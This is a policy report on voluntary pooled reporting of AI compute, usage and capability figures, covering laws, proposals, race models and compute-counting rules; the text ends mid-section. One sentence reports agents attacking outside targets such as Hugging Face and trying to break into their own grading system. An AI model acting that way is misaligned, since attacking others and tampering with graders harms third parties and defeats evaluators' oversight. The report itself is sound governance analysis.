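# Voluntary shared reporting of compute and capability data among AI developers

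## What shared reporting is and what developers already disclose

In shared reporting of compute and capability data, competing AI developers would voluntarily send figures to a common reporting body, which would check them, combine them and report the result. The figures would cover the computing power used to build AI models, how much companies and their customers use those models, and what the models can do. Shared reporting matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

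No reporting body of this kind appears to be operating as of early December 2026. Companies publish some figures themselves, outside researchers estimate others, and a few laws require developers to report to governments. Several proposals since 2023 come closer to a common pool, though each differs from it in an important way.

### Compute, deployment and capability

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting the weights to improve its output. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train the model.

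Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, trains a model called L-4 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number formats common in training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 100,000 chips running for about 7.8 million seconds perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). Larkfield then uses another 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. This brings the total for L-4 to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute data also cover the number of chips a company can use. Since most large developers use several types of chip, analysts convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Larkfield has 600,000 H100-equivalents.

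Deployment data describe how models are used. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and its volume can be measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), computing time or users. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) divides inference into external, which includes a company's web, desktop and programming-interface products, and internal, which includes evaluations, the company's own coding agents and the trial runs of reinforcement learning. Chip time spent on those trial runs is inference, because a model is producing output, but it is also part of training, because the results are used to update the weights. A reporting body that did not decide in advance how to classify this time could count it twice or leave it out.

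Capability data are mostly the results of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under stated conditions. These conditions include the harness, meaning the software, tools and memory that testers give the model. An evaluation may measure ordinary skill at programming or mathematics, or it may test for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. A newer measure is research automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems carry out.

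### One developer, four channels

Larkfield released L-4 in March. Since August its engineers have worked with an unreleased successor, L-5, which uses a quarter of the company's chips. How much outsiders learn about this depends on the channel the information comes through.

The first is the company's own publication. On release day, Larkfield publishes a system card, a document that describes a model's test results and safeguards, and perhaps a user count. Larkfield chooses the tests and the date. The card doesn't give the model's training compute or mention L-5. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a 2023 post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Mulani and Whittlestone noted that labs used to disclose compute and design details with large new models, until OpenAI declined to do so for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. They expected labs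 to become more secretive and to wait longer between developing a capability and announcing it.

To make company publication much more informative, Dean and Larsen propose that each developer log every workload and publish a breakdown of its computing by use, for example every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the breakdown. One of their sample disclosures attributes 64% of computing to research that advances capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% to idle chips. A reader could see from such a breakdown that Larkfield's internal work had grown. But the percentages would not show how many chips a company has, and since each company would report separately, anyone who wanted an industry total would have to find the chip counts elsewhere and calculate it.

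Outside researchers can estimate some of those counts from chip sales and data-centre power. They might put Larkfield's stock between 450,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents and guess L-4's training compute to within a factor of two or three. They would have little evidence of how Larkfield divides its compute between customers and internal research, and might not know that L-5 existed.

Reports required by governments can contain exact figures and information that a company would not publish. But officials keep these reports confidential, and each authority receives only what its own statute covers.

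Suppose instead that Larkfield and four rivals contribute to a pooled report, sending their figures to a reporting body under the same definitions. The body announces that the five companies together used 22% of their computing capacity to run unreleased models on research, up from 9% a year earlier. Neither the system cards nor the outside estimates would have shown that increase. Readers still would not know that Larkfield's share was 25% while one rival's was 5%, and they would learn nothing about a sixth developer that did not take part. If Larkfield misreported its data, the combined figure would also be wrong, and the public could not tell.

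### What governments require

Most of the relevant laws apply to developers based on how much training compute they use, but seldom require them to report that amount.

| Instrument | Trigger | Recipient | Compute figure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (in force until January 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences; also large computing clusters | Federal government | Yes for clusters; unspecified for models |
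| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | General-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission and its AI Office | Yes, in documentation available on request |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A provider's signature | AI Office | Yes, as an entry in a documentation form |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
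| New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The public; an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10²⁶ operations | The public; a new Under Secretary of Commerce | No, in neither the transparency report nor the registration |

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers above the threshold to tell the federal government about their training activities, the ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observes that the order did not specify what those reports had to contain. It was more specific about hardware, requiring companies with very large computing clusters to report the location and total computing power of each one. President Trump revoked the order in January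 2025, and none of the later American measures in the table restores that duty.

The EU AI Act has the clearest requirement for a compute figure. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes its training compute and give it to the AI Office on request. If training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission. The code of practice, which is one way for providers to show compliance, includes a form with an entry for training compute. The AI Office could therefore obtain Larkfield's figure of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for L-4, but would have to keep it confidential. The documentation does not cover Larkfield's 600,000 chips, and it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model like L-5, which is used only within the company. The Act also does not require the Commission to publish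 compute totals across companies.

California took another approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy: companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the claims. Developers publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. None of these disclosures includes a compute figure. Larkfield must count its training compute to find out whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to disclose the total. Officials learn that L-4 used more than 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it exceeded that threshold by 10% or tenfold. New York's RAISE Act is largely similar and takes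 effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

The federal bill would not close this gap. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, lists eleven items for the transparency report that must accompany a new model, from its release date to the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. Training compute is not among them. The registration statement for large developers covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. (The bill's text misprints the threshold, with a multiplication sign in place of the exponent; the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) correctly gives it as 10²⁶.) Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use roughly every three months, so officials should learn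 of a model like L-5. The bill does provide for one pooled report. From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress anonymised, aggregated information each year on safety incidents, but not on compute or use.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Two other House bills would each fill part of the gap. One would have the Federal Trade Commission set transparency rules for developers, and its sponsors want the disclosures to include details of the computing power used in training, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. The other, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act of August 2026, would let federal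 evaluators request a developer's internal metrics on AI-assisted development, with estimates of how much work goes through without human review. Participation in those evaluations would stay voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

The White House has concentrated on access and internal controls. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that its June 2026 order sought early access to models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that six companies accepted in December under a separate voluntary accord: an external auditor, a review by a board committee and minimum standards for internal controls. An auditor inside Larkfield might well come across its compute records, but the milestones do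 not require the company to report them.

### Proposals for a common recipient

Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal comes closest to a voluntary pool. They proposed that frontier developers send the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" on each new model that was especially compute-intensive or general in its abilities. A developer would file a first version before training the model, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and afterwards. The report would give the number of FLOP used, the training time, the number and type of chips, the network connecting them, and the location and provider of the computing. It would also fully describe the evaluations, including those for cyber-offence, self-proliferation and weapon design. A policy manager and two specialists would study the reports and advise the rest of government.

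Mulani and Whittlestone paired these data because compute figures help officials forecast the next models and follow gains in efficiency, while evaluations indicate what a given model might do once it is in use. Early access to a finished model would not replace either, since it comes late and some facts about a model cannot be learned by using it. The two also warned that a developer may stop running a test if it expects trouble from a bad result. They suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, and perhaps protection from liability. They favoured a single recipient partly because mandatory or duplicate requests might reduce the amount and quality of what companies shared. As a design for a shared body, the plan lacks regular figures on the volume of use and on a company's whole chip stock, and it would not give developers combined statistics. But its voluntary character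 still suits British policy. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes mandatory reporting. Each national government would run a confidential database, and developers would have to register every qualifying model before deploying it publicly. An entry would cover the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, the hardware in general terms, the training data, the evaluation results and the model's functions. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover, and businesses that use frontier models would have to check that those models were registered. The registry is meant to be minimal, with no licensing and little paperwork beyond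 information that companies already hold. For this report's purposes, its weakness is that the duty to register begins only when a company prepares to deploy a model publicly, so Larkfield could use L-5 internally for a year without registering it.

Kolt and colleagues address which information rivals should see, a question the other two proposals mostly avoid. They divide the information by recipient. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive reports on risk assessments, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and safety measures, though a developer would receive them only if it contributed its own. Only governments would receive usage statistics and details of current and upcoming training runs, including compute. If L-5 helped someone break into a network, Larkfield's competitors would read about the incident but not about the model's architecture, training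 methods or compute. They concede that this division is hard to maintain, since a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

Under this division, most of what a compute-reporting body would handle is information that competitors should not receive. The paper addresses the exposure of individual companies' secrets and does not consider industry totals as a compromise. It does propose anonymised reports, but warns that readers might identify a developer from the evaluations it had run. It is an open question for the design of a reporting body whether totals from a handful of companies would conceal any better.

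Developers have so far organised around safety practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, exchanges safety information among its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body of US securities brokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Neither organisation currently pools compute, deployment and capability figures.

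## Deciding what the reports are for

A reporting body needs to decide what its reports are for before it defines any measure, because the four main candidate purposes call for quite different data. An industry total that is a year old and rounded to the nearest tenth may be good enough for a forecaster but useless for enforcing an agreement. The margins and delays below are rough judgements, because no published standard sets these requirements.

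| Use | Data | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common picture of the pace of progress | Industry totals for training compute and capacity; the share of compute that goes to internal research; research automation | Within about 25%, if the error stays the same from one report to the next | Every three to six months |
| Early warning of a jump in capability | Evaluation results for each developer's newest internal model, and its effect on the speed of research | Coarse: whether the model has passed a set level | Within days |
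| Forecasts and public policy | The same totals over many years, with stable definitions and error ranges | Growth rates matter more than levels | Yearly |
| A factual basis for agreements to slow development | Each developer's figure for whatever the agreement limits | An error smaller than any breach worth committing | Before a breach brings a lasting lead |

A common picture would be useful because much of the evidence about the pace of AI progress comes from the companies whose work is in question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports a similar claim with unpublished internal data. Outsiders can't tell from one company's records whether its rivals have sped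 up too, but they could from a data series pooled across companies.

For this purpose, and for forecasting, consistency matters more than accuracy. If the body misses 30% of all training compute every year, the reported total still doubles when the true total doubles. But if better bookkeeping cuts the omission to 10% in the second year, the reported total rises by 157%. A legislator who read that figure might set a threshold based on growth that came partly from the change in bookkeeping.

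Policymakers also need data collected before they have to act. AI Futures, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could already require companies to pace their work, and that preparation would make this more effective and less costly. One reader objected that no law gives the government that power. Either way, officials can't reconstruct several years of comparable data at short notice.

Early warning needs figures for individual developers, because an average can hide a jump. If AI systems carry out 20% of the research at each of five equal-sized companies, and the share at one of them rises to 60%, the average rises only to 28%. A reader can't tell this from a gain of eight points at every company. Early warning also needs prompt reports. A quarterly report published two months after the quarter ends could describe a jump five months late, and by then the new model may have helped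 to build the next one. Anthropic is testing a rule that keeps a newly trained frontier model out of work on its successors for 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A report meant to inform a decision during such a wait has to arrive before the wait ends.

The reports an agreement needs depend on what it limits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists several possibilities from Amodei's essay: caps on training compute, rules on the structure of training runs, limits on using AI to improve AI, and checkpoints at which a model with a given ability must meet safety conditions before work continues. Precision matters most near a cap. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP and Larkfield reports 9 × 10²⁶ by a method that may be 20% too low or too high, nobody can tell whether it complied. Diario TI's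 *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei has since come to prefer capability thresholds to compute caps. Compliance would then depend on evaluation results.

### The problem of slowing down alone

The fourth use has the most prominent supporters. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It called for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace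 the Frontier*. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi interprets most signatories as wanting AI to keep moving fast but fearing a much sharper acceleration.

Companies that agree on the danger still need outside help to slow down because they face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that slows while its rivals carry on loses customers, staff and influence, and the industry's pace may hardly change. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Shared reporting would help provide that verification.

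Whether sharing information is enough to get companies to slow down depends on the payoffs. In an example where Larkfield has one rival, Fenwick, each company gets 4 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Larkfield then does best by slowing if it thinks the chance that Fenwick will slow is above two in three. Credible figures from Fenwick could raise Larkfield's estimate above that level, and then no penalty would be needed to get Larkfield to slow.

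If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Larkfield then scores higher by racing whatever Fenwick does, so proof that Fenwick has slowed gives Larkfield no reason to follow. Reports can still help if the companies face the choice repeatedly, because each can threaten to resume racing if it catches the other cheating. If these are monthly payoffs over a year, two companies that keep the agreement get 48 points each. A company that cheats unnoticed for D months gets 5 points a month during that time and 2 a month afterwards, or 24 + 3D in total. It gains by cheating only if it stays undetected for more than eight months. An annual report would be too slow here, and a quarterly one might be too if an early lead were permanent.

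Amodei's essay, published on September 12, follows the same reasoning. Besides the acceleration, he cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system grading them. He proposed three steps: third-party evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that any real slowdown always depended on someone else.

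That criticism needs some updating, because a developer will slow down a little on its own. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in starting to train its next model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Pausing alone for much longer would mean giving up the lead.

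The other chief executives who endorsed pacing may not have meant the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release. If Larkfield did that, it would release new capabilities less often while L-5 kept improving inside the company. A reporting body that collected only deployment data would wrongly record a slowdown in development.

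### China, incumbents and other objections

Many critics expect American restraint to hand the lead to China. President Trump dismissed Amodei's worries and said that whoever wins with AI wins, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. The first Chinese response did not suggest much interest in joining. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly.

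Amodei answers that the US can restrain China by other means, such as export controls on chips, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows. But Amodei puts the lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and a reporting body made up of American companies would not measure it. Its members could learn that they had all slowed down without learning whether the lead was large enough to let them do so safely. This gap is serious if the reports are meant to support an agreement among US companies, but matters less if they are only meant to give a common picture of the American industry.

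The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to the China problem. The model produces four situations, depending on the gap between the players, the size of the prize and how bad losing control would be: both pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Better information plainly helps in the third situation, but in the fourth the laggard may learn from it that its chance has come. According to the column, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect.

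According to the same column, arms treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a reason to doubt any agreement that relies on outside observation, and a good reason to collect figures from inside the companies, if someone can check them.

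Other critics think established companies are protecting themselves. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a case of raising rivals' costs, because a constraint that Anthropic accepts for itself becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich companies could afford to comply with such rules, and that newcomers would suffer. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that the commercial race is dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning.

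These objections are strongest against licences and mandatory checkpoints, which can keep today's leading companies ahead. Filing a few figures is much less of a burden for a newcomer, particularly if small developers are exempt. Still, the leading companies would probably write the definitions, and a scheme that let them monitor one another's output could help them run a cartel. The companies could also be acting out of self-interest and still file true and useful reports. *The New Indian Express* adds that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which would be surprising if the company had captured its regulators.

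Pressure also comes from the opposite side, with Representative Greg Casar calling a slowdown insufficient and seeking to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would need company-level figures at least as much as a slowdown would.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

All of this assumes that developers behave better when they know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that was circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016, casts doubt on that assumption.

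In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

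Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing, and that level depends on what it knows. With two teams, the solutions are as follows, and s can never exceed 1:

- No information: the teams know no capabilities, not even their own. Both choose s = μ/(2e).
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability and chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- Public information: each team knows both capabilities. A leader that is ahead by Δ can afford at most s = Δ/e.

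The last formula is easiest to follow at full enmity, where e = 1. Larkfield's safety can't exceed its lead, because otherwise Fenwick could win by dropping its own precautions altogether. In this example, μ is also 1, Larkfield's capability is 0.8, and Fenwick's is 0.6.

| What the teams know | Larkfield's safety | Fenwick's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
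| Their own capability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 60% |
| Both capabilities | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

Larkfield wins every time, though only barely in the last row, and it takes more risk as the two companies learn more. If Fenwick's capability were just 0.1, however, public information would let Larkfield see that it leads by 0.7. It would then choose a safety level of 0.7, cutting the risk to 30%, whereas with private information it would still choose 0.4. Knowing the size of its lead therefore makes the leader less safe when the lead is narrow and safer when it is wide.

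The three concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas support this better for knowledge of a team's own capability than for knowledge of its rivals'. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities in this example, the risk is 50% with no information and 67% with either private or public information. If enmity falls to 0.5, the average risk is 56% with private information and can be as low as 42% with public information. If enmity stays at 1 but μ doubles, so that skill counts for more relative to corner-cutting, the average risk is lower with private information (33%) than with public (42%). Real developers already have a fair idea of their own capability, so a reporting body would move them from private towards public information. In the model, that change can raise the average risk, lower it or leave it the same.

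In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the problem without assuming that the highest score always wins. In their model, a lead improves a team's chances, and it improves them more when the race is more decisive. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because teams gain more by giving up safety. In a simplified case, two equally capable teams know that they are level, and each cares only about its own safe victory. If lowering its safety level by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, raises a team's chance of winning by ten percentage points, both settle at 0.5. If it raises the chance by twenty points, both settle at 0.25. In the earlier model, where the slightest edge wins outright, they would settle at 0.

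Emery-Xu and his colleagues also found that disclosure makes teams compete harder if they learn they are close, but lets them ease off if they learn they are far apart. When the second effect is larger, openness lowers the risk on balance, contrary to the earlier warning.

Which effect would dominate among today's developers depends partly on how close they are. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, reports would mostly confirm that the race is close, which is the bad case in both models. Talk of a winner-take-all race makes this worse, because companies that believe it will treat small leads as decisive. However, rivals can already compare released AI models, so a reporting body would mostly add information about chip stocks and unreleased systems like L-5. The teams in both models also cannot make a binding agreement, so the models describe how information affects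 a race that nobody is trying to restrain.

### Uses that survive when a laggard can see the gap

Reports can fairly easily provide a common picture and support long-range forecasts without revealing much about any one company. Suppose a report puts the combined stock of five developers at 3 million H100-equivalents. Larkfield can subtract its own 600,000 and calculate that its four rivals average 600,000 each, but it can't tell whether they all have the same amount or one has 1.5 million. Forecasters lose little if the body publishes six months late, and by then the figures are a poorer guide to the current gap between developers.

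Early warning is harder to reconcile with the race models. If the body announced that one member's model had passed a dangerous level, every other member would know it was behind and might respond by cutting its own testing. The warning should go first to the model's developer and to a government office that can act on it. Rivals would hear later, or hear only about the hazard they need to defend against. Members would share less with each other this way, but warning all of them immediately could speed up the development of dangerous models.

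Agreements do need company-level data, but the timing matters. If companies exchange individual figures before accepting a limit, those that are behind learn how far they trail the leader, and no company has agreed to restraint in return. Once a limit exists, the body can report only whether each company is within it. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, Fenwick would learn that Larkfield was within the limit, but not whether it had used 2 × 10²⁶ or 9 × 10²⁶. Negotiating the limit is awkward because nobody can choose a sensible cap without knowing roughly where everyone stands. During the negotiation, an intermediary would have to hold the individual figures and propose a limit without showing them to the other companies.

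## Counting training compute the same way

Two developers could train identical models and report training compute that differs by a factor of two because one counted work that the other left out. A reporting body has to decide how its members count compute and what they include before it can add up their figures.

### From the model or from the chips

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) The first starts from the model. For every token in the training data, the computer makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs two operations per weight. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which makes six operations in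 all:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In this formula, N is the number of parameters, essentially the model's weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula fits a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some parts of its network, so N has to be the number of active parameters. If a model has 10¹² parameters but uses only 10¹¹ for each token, a developer that enters the larger number overstates its compute tenfold. Developers also need to agree on what counts as an operation. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, and Epoch AI counts that step as two operations to match the way chip speeds are usually quoted. A developer that counted it as one would report half as much compute.

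The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, chiefly the work of relating each token to the others in a text, which grows with the text's length. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tests the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Each training token takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations, and the formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the whole run. A detailed calculation that accounts for very long texts, about 5% of the training, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The formula's result is therefore about 6% too low, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A developer that trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

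The second method, which the L-4 example used earlier, starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is plausible, since large runs usually take two to four months. The peak speed must match the number format used in training. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit but combines its 8-bit utilisation percentage with the 16-bit peak speed will report half the compute it used.

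Chip records cover everything run on the developer's own hardware, however unusual the training technique, but they don't show what the work was for and leave out work the developer ran on machines it doesn't own. The formula can assign operations to each training stage, but it requires the model's size and the amount of data, which developers guard more closely than their chip records. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with wide variation.

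### When the two figures disagree

Larkfield's rival Fenwick trains a model called F-2, with 10¹¹ active parameters, on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Fenwick's log shows 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days. That makes 2.07 × 10²⁵, or 73% more. Fenwick's engineers can account for the difference (for simplicity, only the main run recomputed anything):

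| Work on the chips | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Main training run, by the formula | 1.20 × 10²⁵ |
| Recomputation during the main run | 0.40 × 10²⁵ |
| A branch that Fenwick abandoned | 0.22 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Total in the chip log | 2.07 × 10²⁵ |

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations here. The abandoned branch was a version of F-2 that Fenwick trained for a while and dropped. The last item is further training after the main run, which was not included in the formula's result because Fenwick entered only the main run's tokens.

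This explanation works only if the 40% counts every operation the chips performed. Many developers instead report model FLOP utilisation, calculated from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations the model needs for each token. That measure excludes recomputation. If Fenwick's 40% were measured this way, recomputation could explain none of the gap, and the engineers would have another 4 × 10²⁴ operations to account for. A utilisation figure is of little use to a reporting body unless the developer also explains how it was measured.

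Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean, though an annex to their study says the harmonic mean. For F-2 these averages are 1.58 × 10²⁵ and 1.52 × 10²⁵ respectively. Neither average corresponds to a definite set of training runs, because the chip log includes the abandoned branch and the formula leaves out training that shaped the final model. Averaging is a reasonable fallback when nobody can explain the gap between the estimates. When the developer can itemise the gap, as Fenwick can, the reporting body should ask for the items and apply one set of rules to them. For F-2, counting the main run and the later training gives 1.45 × 10²⁵.

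### The Forum's rules and the Commission's

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief with seven recommendations, is the nearest thing to an industry standard. Its closest official counterpart is an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which helps companies work out whether their models cross the thresholds in the EU AI Act.

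| Question | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Do operations in different number formats count equally? | Yes | Yes |
| Which method? | Either; the formula is more precise and often preferable | Either, as appropriate |
| Does recomputation count? | No | It need not |
| Do discarded branches count? | No | Not if they contributed only lessons for the researchers |
| What about models built from other models? | Count all the parts if the developer then trains them together | Count the compute behind any weights merged or reused |
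| How much error is acceptable? | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |
| Which versions of a model? | Only the best variant of each foundation model in a set period, such as six months | No equivalent rule in the annex |

The two agree on most of the questions F-2 raises. Both would leave the recomputation out of the count, along with the abandoned branch if none of its weights or data went into the finished model. The Commission clearly includes the later training, because its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Forum's brief is less clear on this and does not mention reinforcement learning.

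Both sets of rules are meant for determining whether a particular model exceeds a threshold, so some of them are poorly suited to a data series. A 30% margin may be tolerable for a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP, but two reports at opposite ends of that margin could show 86% growth when compute had not changed. The Forum's 5% limit is better suited to tracking growth, although it covers only approximations in the calculation, not errors in the underlying records.

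The rule on variants causes a different problem. If Larkfield made five specialised versions of L-4, each with a further 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, reporting only the best would leave 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP out of the industry total. The Forum adopted the rule because assessing every variant would be extremely expensive. That is fair where each report requires many tests, but adding another line to a compute return costs far less.

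It is harder to decide whether to count discarded branches. Leaving them out makes sense if the figure is meant to indicate what a model can do, since a failed experiment adds nothing to the finished weights. But a developer could then double its experimental work without changing its reported training compute. To measure how much effort goes into AI development, the body would want that work reported too, on a separate line.

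### Four hard cases

Reinforcement learning is the largest of the unsettled items. Generating an attempt at a task takes two operations per parameter per token, because it needs only a forward pass, while training on that attempt takes six. If a model makes 100 attempts of equal length and the developer trains on ten, the attempts use 200 units of compute and the training uses 60. A developer that applied the usual formula to the ten would report 60 of the 260 units. If all of L-4's reinforcement learning worked this way, its reported total would fall from 4 × 10²⁶ to about 3.2 × 10²⁶.

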